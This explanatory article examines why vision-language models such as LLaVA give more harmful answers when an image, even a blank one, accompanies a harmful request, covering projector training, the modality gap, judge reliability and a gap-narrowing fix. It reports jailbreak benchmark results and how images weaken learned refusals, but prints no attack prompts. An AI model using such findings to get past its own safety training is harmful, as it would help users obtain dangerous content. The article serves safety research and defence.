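# How the mismatch between image and text representations weakens refusal in vision-language models

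## How does a vision-language model join images to text, and where does it learn to refuse?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A common way to build one is to attach an image-processing network to an existing language model. That language model has already been trained, mostly on text, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Several research groups have found that the combined model refuses less often when a picture comes with the request. One explanation is that the model encodes an image so differently from text with the same content that the image doesn't trigger the learned refusal. Whether this mismatch explains the drop in refusals depends a good deal on how the parts are connected and what each of them learned in training.

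### From pixels to an answer

The standard example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built from existing parts in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those vectors into the format of the language model's input. The language model, or backbone, then processes them together with the user's words and writes the answer. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its backbone is Vicuna, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. Many safety studies use LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented later the same year in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

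LLaVA-1.5 resizes an uploaded photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. Its image encoder divides the photograph into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The projector then passes each vector separately through two layers of weights with a simple nonlinear function between them. In the 13-billion-parameter version, whose dimensions *X-LLaVA* (2024) lists, each resulting vector has 5,120 numbers, the same as the vectors the language model uses to represent words.

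The model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps seven of them, and looks up a 5,120-number vector for each in a fixed table. It then joins the image vectors and text vectors into a single sequence of 583, nearly 99 percent of which come from the image. The format doesn't mark which vectors came from the image. The backbone runs the sequence through its layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version), and at each layer every position draws information from the positions before it. The model predicts the next token from the last position, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector that encodes it there.

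Image and word vectors have the same width, but they often lie far apart. The table holds a limited number of word vectors, while the projector can put an image vector anywhere in a space of 5,120 dimensions. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured distances between image and text vectors in a LLaVA model that were more than thirty times as large as those among text vectors.

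Later models changed the number of image vectors more than the overall design. LLaVA-NeXT splits a large image into several views and can pass 2,880 vectors to its backbone. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5 (2025) accepts 448-pixel images but merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, so a single view yields 256 vectors.

Another way to join images and text is cross-attention, which DeepMind's Flamingo used in 2022. Extra layers inside the language model let each text position draw on the image vectors, which stay outside the text sequence. Other developers train one network on images and text together from the start, so images are not added to a model already trained on text alone. Whether models trained this way refuse more consistently has to be measured.

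### What the projector learns

LLaVA's training has two stages, and the projector gets its basic shape in the first. Liu and colleagues took about 595,000 pairs of images and captions (558,000 for LLaVA-1.5), froze the encoder and the backbone, and adjusted only the projector. For each pair the model receives the image and an instruction to describe it briefly, and the original caption counts as the right answer. Leaving out the instruction, the quantity that training minimises is

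loss = −log P(caption | projected image vectors)

where P is the probability that the frozen backbone gives to the caption. If the caption is "a knife on a wooden board" and the backbone gives those words a low probability, the loss is high, and training moves the projector's weights so that the same image next time produces vectors that make the words likelier. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM".

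The formula has no term for safety, and it contains no harmful requests or refusals. The loss rewards a projector for conveying "knife" well enough to get the caption right, whether or not its vectors would trigger the same reaction as the word "knife" in a threatening sentence. The formula also has no term for closeness to text, so the projector can place image vectors in any region of the space from which the backbone produces the right caption.

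In the second stage, developers train the projector and the backbone together on questions about images, with the encoder still frozen. The loss is the same, except that the model now also conditions on the user's instruction. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 samples at this stage. They covered visual question answering, reading text in images, locating objects and describing scenes, and included 40,000 text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats people had with ChatGPT. The published list includes no dataset made for safety. Any refusals the model saw at this stage were probably incidental ones in the ShareGPT chats, which had no images.

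### Where refusal comes from

Safety training happens earlier, in the backbone. In its simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to predict the refusal. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this works. More than seventy annotators checked question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, then ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team used the rankings to train two scoring models. The reward model R gives a higher score to a more helpful answer, and the cost model C gives a positive score to a harmful answer and a negative score to a harmless one. The team then fine-tuned a language model, Alpaca-7B, to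 minimise the average of −R + λC, where λ is a weight that grows as long as the average cost stays above zero. This training rewards helpful answers but penalises harmful ones more heavily as λ grows. All the material was text, and the average question had fewer than 14 words.

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ShareGPT chats with supervised learning. They did not use reinforcement learning, which Meta used for Llama-2-Chat, its 2023 chat model. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT's refusals in those chats. This worked rather well on text. When Ji and colleagues asked four models 140 provocative questions, Vicuna-7B was about as safe as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

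A vision-language model seems to inherit most of its refusals from this earlier training. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote captions for some 20,000 harmful pictures and tested three vision-language models and their backbones on the captions. On captions about knives, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer 88.7 percent of the time and its backbone 89.0 percent, so adding vision had barely changed how safely it handled text. When the picture replaced the caption, the refusals almost disappeared.

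Safety training may not carry over to images because it adjusts the backbone's weights so that certain representations lead to a refusal, and all of its examples entered the model as word vectors. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of language models, suggests that safety training may cover less ground than a model's other abilities, so a model can understand a request in an unfamiliar form and still not refuse it. Images fit that description, since LLaVA learned to use them from training with hardly any refusals in it. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) propose a geometric explanation. Because the encoder and the backbone were trained separately, their representations lie in different regions, and an image pulls the representation of the whole request away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse.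 In three models, they found that inputs with and without images form separate clusters, as the hypothesis predicts, though such clusters could also exist without affecting refusal.

Refusal might also weaken without such a shift, because the second training stage changes the backbone's own weights. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used automatic filters to remove unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data and trained Llama-2-Chat on the rest. When they tested the model on text alone, harmful answers to harmful requests had risen from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, report nearly unchanged text scores. The two studies used different backbones and different tests, and either difference could matter. Xu and colleagues asked models to describe harmful content, while Lee and colleagues used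 collections of harmful requests, some of them disguised.

In the reverse experiment, Lee and colleagues gave a vision-language model, Tulu-2-VL, more safety training using only text. Harmful answers fell from 64.7 to 40.9 percent on text, but only from 95.4 to 90.8 percent on image benchmarks. The training was not very effective even on text. Little of its effect carried over to images, which is hard to explain by erosion alone.

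### Two meanings of alignment, and the modality gap

The word "alignment" can be confusing in this literature because it has two senses. Vision-language alignment means fitting image vectors to a language model so that it can use them, which is the purpose of the first stage of LLaVA's training. Safety alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, which here means refusing harmful requests. A model can have either without the other. LLaVA's projector aligns images with text well enough for the model to produce good captions, but training the projector does not teach the model to refuse. A text-only chatbot may refuse reliably even though it has no images to align. Liu, Shang and colleagues connect the two senses by hypothesizing that imperfect alignment of images with text causes a loss of safety alignment.

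That imperfection has a name, the modality gap: the distance between the regions that image and text representations occupy. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described it, in CLIP and similar models. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption while lowering the similarity between mismatched pairs. One might expect images and captions to end up mixed together. Liang and colleagues found them in two separate regions, and defined the gap as the difference between the centres:

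gap = average of the image vectors − average of the text vectors

In CLIP, where every vector has length 1, the gap measured 0.82.

Liang and colleagues say the gap between image and text representations begins before training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. Different random initializations give different cones, so two encoders start apart even when they process the same data. CLIP's training objective then preserves the separation. Later researchers have proposed other causes, including too little training, mismatched pairs, and training data in which image and caption carry unequal information; *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews them. Liang and colleagues did not regard the gap as a defect to remove, and they found that widening it sometimes improved CLIP's accuracy.

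LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so the gap relevant to refusal is the one between projected image vectors and the backbone's own word vectors, both at the input and in later layers. Yang and colleagues measure it there. This gap and CLIP's have the same name and general form, but a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

### Counting unsafe answers

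A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. To find out how often this happens, researchers give a model a set of N harmful requests, have a judge J label each answer y, and calculate

unsafe-response rate = (number of answers y that J labels harmful) / N

The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers a judge flags. Many papers use this name even when the requests are plain and involve no attack. If the judge flags the answers to 300 of 750 requests, the rate is 40 percent.

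Researchers nearly always use another program to judge the model's answers. Yang and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on the BeaverTails labels, and Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. Liu, Shang and colleagues instead prompted a general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to decide whether an answer was safe, and treated a safe answer as equivalent to a refusal. The crudest method is to search for stock apologies. Lee and colleagues used it only to count how often a model refused harmless requests.

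These choices greatly affect the result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic verdicts with human majority votes on 596 answers. A trained classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, while three chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent. If a model gave harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, the classifier would report a rate of about 49 percent and the chat models would report rates from about 3 to 33 percent, ignoring false alarms.

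*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with four widely used judges doing little better than chance against 6,642 human labels on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. But the labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so accuracy over all of a model's answers would be higher. Human and automatic totals were close in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), where human raters called 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. However, totals can be close even when judges disagree on individual answers, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges on individual answers.

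Rates from two papers with different judges are therefore hardly comparable. Comparing results with and without an image, within one paper and under the same judge, is much more reliable but still imperfect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy varies with the model and the kind of attack, and an image may change the style of an answer as well as its content. A difference of five percentage points between the two conditions could come from the judge, but a difference of fifty is very unlikely to.

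## Does adding an image make a model refuse less?

Adding an image made most of the vision-language models that researchers tested in early 2024 refuse less. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) sent 750 harmful instructions to six models with and without images, before testing their own attack. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26 percent of the instructions when they were sent as text alone, and to 54 percent when they were sent with a blank image. A blank image adds no information about the request, so its content can't explain the difference.

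### The same requests in four conditions

Li and colleagues covered violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. For each category, they had GPT-4 list 50 keywords and write three instructions for each keyword, so that each instruction names one harmful thing that a picture could show. They searched Google for pictures of each keyword and kept the one that best matched it according to CLIP. All the instructions state the harm explicitly, so a model could refuse based on the text alone.

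Each instruction went to the original backbone, which had no visual training, and then to the full vision-language model three times: as text only, with a blank image, and with the related harmful image. The table gives the percentage of answers that Beaver-dam-7B classified as unsafe. LoRA, in the second column, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

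| Model | Visual training of the backbone | Backbone alone | Text only | Blank image | Related harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | all weights | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | LoRA | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 62.80 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | none (frozen) | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | not stated | 7.50 | 0.00 | 23.33 | 30.67 |
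| GPT-4V | not stated | 1.07 | 4.80 | 3.87 | 7.20 |

Comparing neighbouring columns helps to separate three possible causes. The main change between the backbone and the text-only condition is visual training, so a rise there would suggest that this training damaged the refusals. The blank image then adds a picture without content, and the related image adds the content. For LLaVA-1.5, the three steps are −2.8, +28.0 and +14.0 percentage points, so two-thirds of the increase over plain text came from adding a blank image. For MiniGPT-4, they are +2.7, +6.0 and +14.7, so adding content had a larger effect than adding a blank image.

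The effect of image content is hard to interpret because the related images were both harmful and relevant to the request. A relevant but harmless image might also make a model more willing to answer, but the study didn't test this.

The zero for Gemini Pro Vision is also uncertain, because it may reflect requests that never reached the model. Google's API could return an error when a request to this model had no image. Even so, the model's rates with images are well above the 7.5 percent for Gemini Pro, the text model that Li and colleagues treated as its backbone.

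### Does visual training erase refusals?

LLaVA-1.5 gave 196 harmful answers on plain text and 406 when a blank image was added. The main rival to the mismatch explanation is that visual training erodes refusal. If this were the only cause, LLaVA-1.5 should also refuse less than its backbone, Vicuna, on plain text, but Vicuna gave 217 harmful answers, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5. The model's weights are the same with and without the image, so a general loss of refusals can't explain the increase.

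MiniGPT-4 allows a stricter test because its developers froze the backbone, so visual training couldn't erase anything it had learned. Harmful answers still rose from 21 with text alone to 66 with a blank image and 176 with a related image.

MiniGPT-4 gave 21 harmful answers on plain text and its frozen backbone gave one, although the two have the same weights. The method must have failed to hold something else constant, perhaps the standard text placed around each request or the way the program sampled words. The same problem may explain some of MiniGPT-v2's rise on plain text from one harmful answer to 65.

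Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) did find damage on text alone in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. On XSTest, a set of questions that tests for both too little and too much caution, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 26.5 percent of the unsafe questions, compared with 9.5 percent for Vicuna. The gap was smaller on AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful instructions, where LLaVA failed to refuse 6.5 percent and Vicuna 3.3 percent. MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse 19 percent of the AdvBench instructions, compared with 0 percent for its backbone, Llama-2-Chat. For these figures, the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, which may partly explain why they saw damage in LLaVA-1.5 and Li and colleagues did not.

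Some of this damage came from harmful material in the training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe. When Zong and colleagues retrained the 7B model without them, its failure rate on the unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5 to 22.5 percent, which is still more than twice Vicuna's rate.

The largest loss of refusal on text is still the 44-point rise in harmful answers that Lee and colleagues measured, also after filtering. That average depends mostly on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. The rate there rose from 10.9 to 58.1 percent, while on SorryBench, whose requests are mostly plainer, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent. Their backbone, Llama-2-Chat, also started out more cautious than Vicuna, so its refusal rate had more room to fall. It refused 68 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest before visual training and about 20 percent afterwards.

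However, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which the fine-tuned backbone was nearly as safe as the original. Visual training can erode refusals, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than forty points, depending on the backbone and the test.

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with their language-model backbones and labelled the answers by hand. All three gave more harmful answers than their backbones. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, but their experiment can't really separate forgetting from the effect of an image, because the vision-language models received an image with every prompt. Even to simulate text-only prompts, the researchers used a white image.

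Refusals in the text-only condition may also not show exactly how much refusal behavior the backbone has kept, because plain text may be an unusual input for a model trained mainly on pictures. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA answers text-only exam questions less accurately than Vicuna, and attributes this to how LLaVA behaves when the image is missing.

Visual training could also weaken refusal in a way that text-only tests wouldn't detect. Nearly all of LLaVA's training examples with pictures end in a helpful answer, so the model may have learned to answer whenever a picture is present. Adding a blank image would then reduce refusals, even if the model still refused text-only requests as often as it did before visual training. MiniGPT-4's backbone was frozen, so it couldn't have learned this, although its projector might have learned to produce vectors that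 encourage an answer.

### Does more tuning mean less safety?

Li and colleagues concluded that the more parameters developers tune, the more safety a model loses. In tests with related harmful images, MiniGPT-4, which has a frozen backbone, gave unsafe responses 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 43.9 percent for MiniGPT-v2, which used LoRA. In the same kind of test, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 62.8 percent with LoRA and 68.1 percent with full tuning.

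The MiniGPT models share a backbone but differ in many other ways. MiniGPT-4 passes an image to the backbone as 32 vectors and MiniGPT-v2 as 256, and their developers trained them on different data. Any of these differences could affect how strongly a picture changes the answer. Showing that tuning was responsible would require training the same model twice on the same data, once with a frozen backbone and once with LoRA.

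The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 are a much fairer comparison, but they differ by only 40 answers out of 750 with related images and 18 with blank ones. On plain text, where damage to the backbone should be easiest to see, the fully tuned version gave four fewer harmful answers than the LoRA version.

In contrast, Zong and colleagues found that models tuned with LoRA refused less often than fully tuned ones. On AdvBench, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 10.6 percent of instructions, compared with 6.5 percent for the fully tuned version, and the 13B models differed in the same direction. After retraining on cleaned data, the 7B versions were almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.8 percent. They suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. If they are right, what a model learns during visual training affects safety more than how many weights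 change, and more tuning doesn't always mean less safety.

### What a blank image changes

The blank-image effect has held up well in LLaVA. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures, using a different judge. Adding a blank image to the request raised the unsafe-response rate from 1.9 percent to 56.9 percent, nearly as high as the 61.5 percent with the original picture. When they replaced the picture with a written caption as a matched text control, the rate was only 5.5 percent. The 13B version and ShareGPT4V, another model built on Vicuna, showed the same pattern.

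All these tests used harmful requests, so they can't show whether an image makes a model worse at recognising harm or less inclined to refuse anything. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky to 655 harmful ones. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, they calculate

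c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]  and  d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent about 1). The refusal threshold, c, goes up as a model refuses less overall. The separation, d′, goes up as its refusals fall more selectively on harmful requests.

One of the models Zhang and colleagues tested was a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had retrained on cleaned data. On plain text it refused 61.8 percent of the harmful requests and 20.9 percent of the harmless ones. With a blank image added, it refused 29.3 percent and 4.8 percent. Its refusals distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before (d′ was 1.11 without the image and 1.12 with it), but it refused far less often (c rose from 0.25 to 1.10). Zhang and colleagues counted refusals without grading the answers, so the fall in refusals is an upper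 limit on the rise in harmful answers.

Adding an image also makes the input longer, which could affect refusal by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same length. The filler moved this model's threshold by about 0.09, compared with 0.84 for the image in the same run. An ordinary photograph had nearly as much effect as a blank image.

They also left the image in the input but prevented later positions from using its vectors. Refusals of harmful requests rose back from 29.2 to 55.0 percent, close to the 61.1 percent for plain text in that run. Most of the drop in these refusals therefore depended on the model using the image vectors, even though the image was empty.

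In LLaVA, the image comes before the request and can alter how the model represents every word after it. Zhang and colleagues put the image after the request in 19 other model settings, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. In that order, the image can't change the representations of the request's words, because each position depends only on earlier ones. The refusal threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings, so an image can change whether a model refuses a request without changing how the model encodes it.

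### GPT-4V and models that become stricter

In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4V gave 36 harmful answers out of 750 on plain text and 29 with a blank image, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4V's low starting rate doesn't explain why the image had no clear effect, since MiniGPT-4 started even lower and its rate tripled with the image.

OpenAI trained GPT-4V differently from LLaVA. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes initial training on text and images, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI also took harmful requests from its text data, replaced some of the words with pictures, and trained the model to refuse the resulting requests. In internal tests after this training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also placed filters around the model, including one that checked text inside images.

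Any of these measures could have made GPT-4V less sensitive to a blank image, and the test by Li and colleagues can't separate their effects. The test also provides little evidence about damage from visual training, because it treats GPT-4 as the backbone of GPT-4V, while OpenAI says the two models had the same training process. On plain text, GPT-4 gave 8 harmful answers and GPT-4V gave 36, but this difference might come from different versions or settings.

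A second LLaVA-1.5-7B model, from Zong and colleagues, gives better evidence that safety training with images matters. They mixed about 3,000 safety examples into its visual training, all with images and many ending in a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues gave this model a blank image, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 87.2 to 95.4 percent, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 56.8 to 71.9 percent. The same blank image had made the version without those examples much less cautious. Both models connect an image encoder to Vicuna in the same way, so the difference probably comes from their training. One plausible reason is that the added examples often paired images with refusals, while the other version's training paired them with helpful answers.

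In the 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, adding a blank image made models refuse more in ten and less in seven, with no clear change in the other five. These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the mismatch explanation, in which an image weakens refusal by moving a request away from familiar text. The researchers don't know what determines whether a given model refuses more or less.

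The effect is also easy to miss in newer models that already refuse nearly every openly harmful request. This may be why *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that images barely changed most models' responses to such requests. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate only from 96.9 to 98.5 percent on harmful requests, but from 50.3 to 77.6 percent on harmless ones.

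## Does a wider gap between image and text make a model less safe?

A wider gap probably makes a model less safe, but the evidence comes mostly from one study of a few models. Yang and colleagues found that vision-language models with a wider modality gap gave harmful answers more often. They then retrained three models with a penalty that narrows the gap, and all three gave fewer harmful answers. The comparison between models covers too few models to be conclusive. The retraining is better evidence, although the penalty may have changed other things besides the gap.

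### How to measure the gap

Yang and colleagues used the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*. Huang and colleagues wanted to judge the first stage of training, usually called pretraining, without having to finish the second. They give a model 100 images and some text, and collect the image vectors and text vectors at each layer of the backbone. At each layer they calculate the Fréchet distance between the two sets, add up the distances, and take the logarithm:

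MIR = log Σₖ Dₖ

D = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½)

Here k is the layer, μᵥ and μₜ are the averages of the image and text vectors, and Σᵥ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how far the vectors spread and in which directions. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Vectors tend to grow longer in deeper layers, so Huang and colleagues first rescale each layer so that its text vectors have an average length of 1. They apply the same factor to the image vectors and discard outliers.

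If each vector were a single number, the distance would be

D = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

Suppose that at the first layer the text values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the image values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The distance is 9² + 3² = 90. If training moves the image values to a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance falls to 3² + 1² = 10. If a later layer has a distance of 2 in both cases, the sum falls from 92 to 12, and its natural logarithm from 4.52 to 2.48. Most of the sum comes from the first layer in both cases. The early layers also contribute most of the sum in real models, because the gap is widest there and narrows towards the middle layers.

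MIR compares the two sets of vectors as wholes. If a model swapped the vectors of a knife picture with those of a kitten picture, the averages and spreads would stay the same, and so would the score. Huang and colleagues found that MIR barely changed when they replaced the captions of 100 pictures with unrelated news text. A low MIR therefore doesn't mean that a model represents a picture of a knife and the word "knife" similarly.

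A large part of the gap is a difference in vector length. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projected image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 have an average length of about 40, compared with 1.08 for the word vectors. Two word vectors at right angles would be about 1.5 apart, while an image vector and a word vector at right angles would be about 40 apart, or 26 times as far. So length alone could account for most of the more than thirtyfold difference in distances that Yang and colleagues found in a LLaVA model.

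*LatentLens* (2026) reports that image vectors are longer than word vectors in all nine combinations of encoder and language model it covers, often by a factor of 10 to 100. But in two of the models that Li, Xue and colleagues measured, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, the image vectors were less than six times as long as the word vectors.

### A correlation from about five models

Yang and colleagues compared each model's MIR with its unsafe-response rate on HADES, the set of 750 harmful requests that Li, Guo and colleagues built, using the version with related photographs from the web. The correlation was 0.71 for MIR after fine-tuning, the second stage of training, and 0.78 for MIR after pretraining. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 that they show no linear trend.) The correlation between a model's MIR at the two stages was 0.93. They published these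 values:

| Model | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (LoRA) | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (LoRA) | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (LoRA), retrained with the penalty | 2.27 | 1.85 |

The paper describes a comparison of five models, which matches the five ordinary models in the table, but its text also names MiniGPT-4, for which the table has no values. With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and with six it must exceed 0.81. The correlations of 0.71 and 0.78 fall below both thresholds. For a correlation of 0.71 among five models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with a very strong relationship, no relationship, or a moderate one in the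 opposite direction.

The correlation of 0.93 would be statistically significant with five independent points, but the five models came from only three pretraining runs. The fully tuned and LoRA versions of LLaVA share a pretrained projector, which is why they have the same MIR in the first column. With three independent points, the correlation would have to reach 0.997 to be significant. The values in the table give a correlation of 0.86 for the five ordinary models, or 0.90 with the retrained one, so the published 0.93 may come from a slightly different set of values.

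Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap emerges during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changed the gap considerably in the two 7B models, narrowing it in one and widening it in the other. Pretraining may not create the gap, since Huang and colleagues found that MIR fell steeply and then levelled off during the training of LLaVA's projector. Pretraining therefore narrowed a gap that was already there. Image vectors may still grow longer at this stage, as *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports for a similar component trained for a Vicuna backbone.

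Even a significant correlation between MIR and safety could have another cause, such as model size. Huang and colleagues measured an MIR of 3.37 for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7B Vicuna backbone and 2.58 with a 13B one, and a similar difference between two sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The 13B models may also refuse more often for reasons unrelated to images. Training data is another possible cause. Longer, more detailed captions lowered MIR, and ShareGPT4V, which has the lowest MIR of the ordinary models, was trained on such captions. Models with lower MIR also tended to score higher on general tests of visual ability, so MIR might partly measure how well a developer trained the whole model.

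Much larger comparisons can mislead in the same way. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) examined 98 CLIP-type models and found that a wider gap went with slightly better accuracy. Model size and similar factors were more strongly related to accuracy, and controlling for them reversed the correlation. Yang and colleagues had only five models, too few to control for such factors.

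### Narrowing the gap during pretraining

ReGap, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, avoids much of this problem. They trained the same model with and without a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors, keeping the backbone, its size and the training data the same. They couldn't use MIR itself as the penalty, because it requires the square root of a large matrix, which is slow and numerically unstable to compute during training. Instead, they used the average squared distance over all pairs of image and text vectors from the same example:

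L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

where the example has m image vectors v and n text vectors t. They added this to the ordinary caption loss, L_pre:

L_total = L_pre + α · L_sim

The squared distances are so large that without a small weight, α, the penalty would be far larger than the caption loss. Yang and colleagues therefore set α to L_pre / L_sim during a warm-up period and then kept it fixed. If the caption loss were 3 and the average squared distance 1,500, α would be 0.002 and the penalty would add 3 to the loss. Halving every distance would cut the penalty to 0.75. Only the projector's weights change at this stage, so training reduces the penalty by moving the image vectors towards the text.

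After fine-tuning, the retrained LLaVA had an MIR of 1.85, compared with 3.81 for the ordinary version. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe responses before and after adding the penalty. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep are other safety benchmarks, in which much of the harmful content is in the image and the text is mild. Vicuna, in the second column, received the requests as text only.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B (LoRA) | ShareGPT4V | MiniGPT-4 |
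|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, original images | 26.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 62.3 → 37.7 | 48.0 → 37.2 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 → 48.0 | 31.5 → 26.0 | 59.5 → 14.8 |
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 → 52.0 | 47.2 → 36.4 | 55.7 → 38.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 → 29.8 | 28.0 → 26.2 | – |
| MM-SafetyBench, written text | 2.6 | 30.4 → 25.9 | 26.6 → 24.7 | – |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 → 36.4 | 34.0 → 28.4 | – |
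| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 → 58.8 | 46.9 → 35.1 | – |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 → 44.8 | 39.5 → 30.6 | 54.4 → 30.1 |

The rate of harmful answers didn't rise on any test for any of the three models. On the web photographs, LLaVA gave about 122 fewer harmful answers out of 750, far more than chance variation in the answers would produce. But the table has only one result for each model and test, so it doesn't show how much the rates would vary between training runs with the same settings.

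LLaVA improved much less when the harm was in the image. Its rate fell by 5 to 16 points on HADES, where the text states the harm, but by 0 to 4.5 points on MM-SafetyBench and 0.2 on FigStep. This makes sense if the penalty mainly keeps an image from interfering with the model's response to harmful text, which wouldn't necessarily teach the model to connect a harmful picture with the corresponding words. ShareGPT4V fits this pattern less well, since its FigStep rate fell by nearly 12 points.

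The MiniGPT-4 results are harder to interpret. Part of that model's original training data was unavailable, so Yang and colleagues trained it on what remained, and it couldn't follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. On the HADES photographs, their version without the penalty gave harmful answers 55.7 percent of the time, compared with the 23.5 percent that Li, Guo and colleagues had measured for MiniGPT-4 with the same kind of images and the same judge. ReGap may therefore have partly repaired a weakness that the original model didn't have. ShareGPT4V was also trained on less data, a quarter of the original set, but it could still complete all the tests.

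LLaVA's average rate of harmful answers was 38 points higher than Vicuna's on text, and ReGap removed only 5.6 of those points, about 15 percent. On web photographs it removed 39 percent of the difference. The retrained LLaVA had a lower MIR than the ordinary ShareGPT4V (1.85 against 2.53) but still gave more harmful answers on average (44.8 percent against 39.5), so MIR alone is a poor guide to which of two models is safer.

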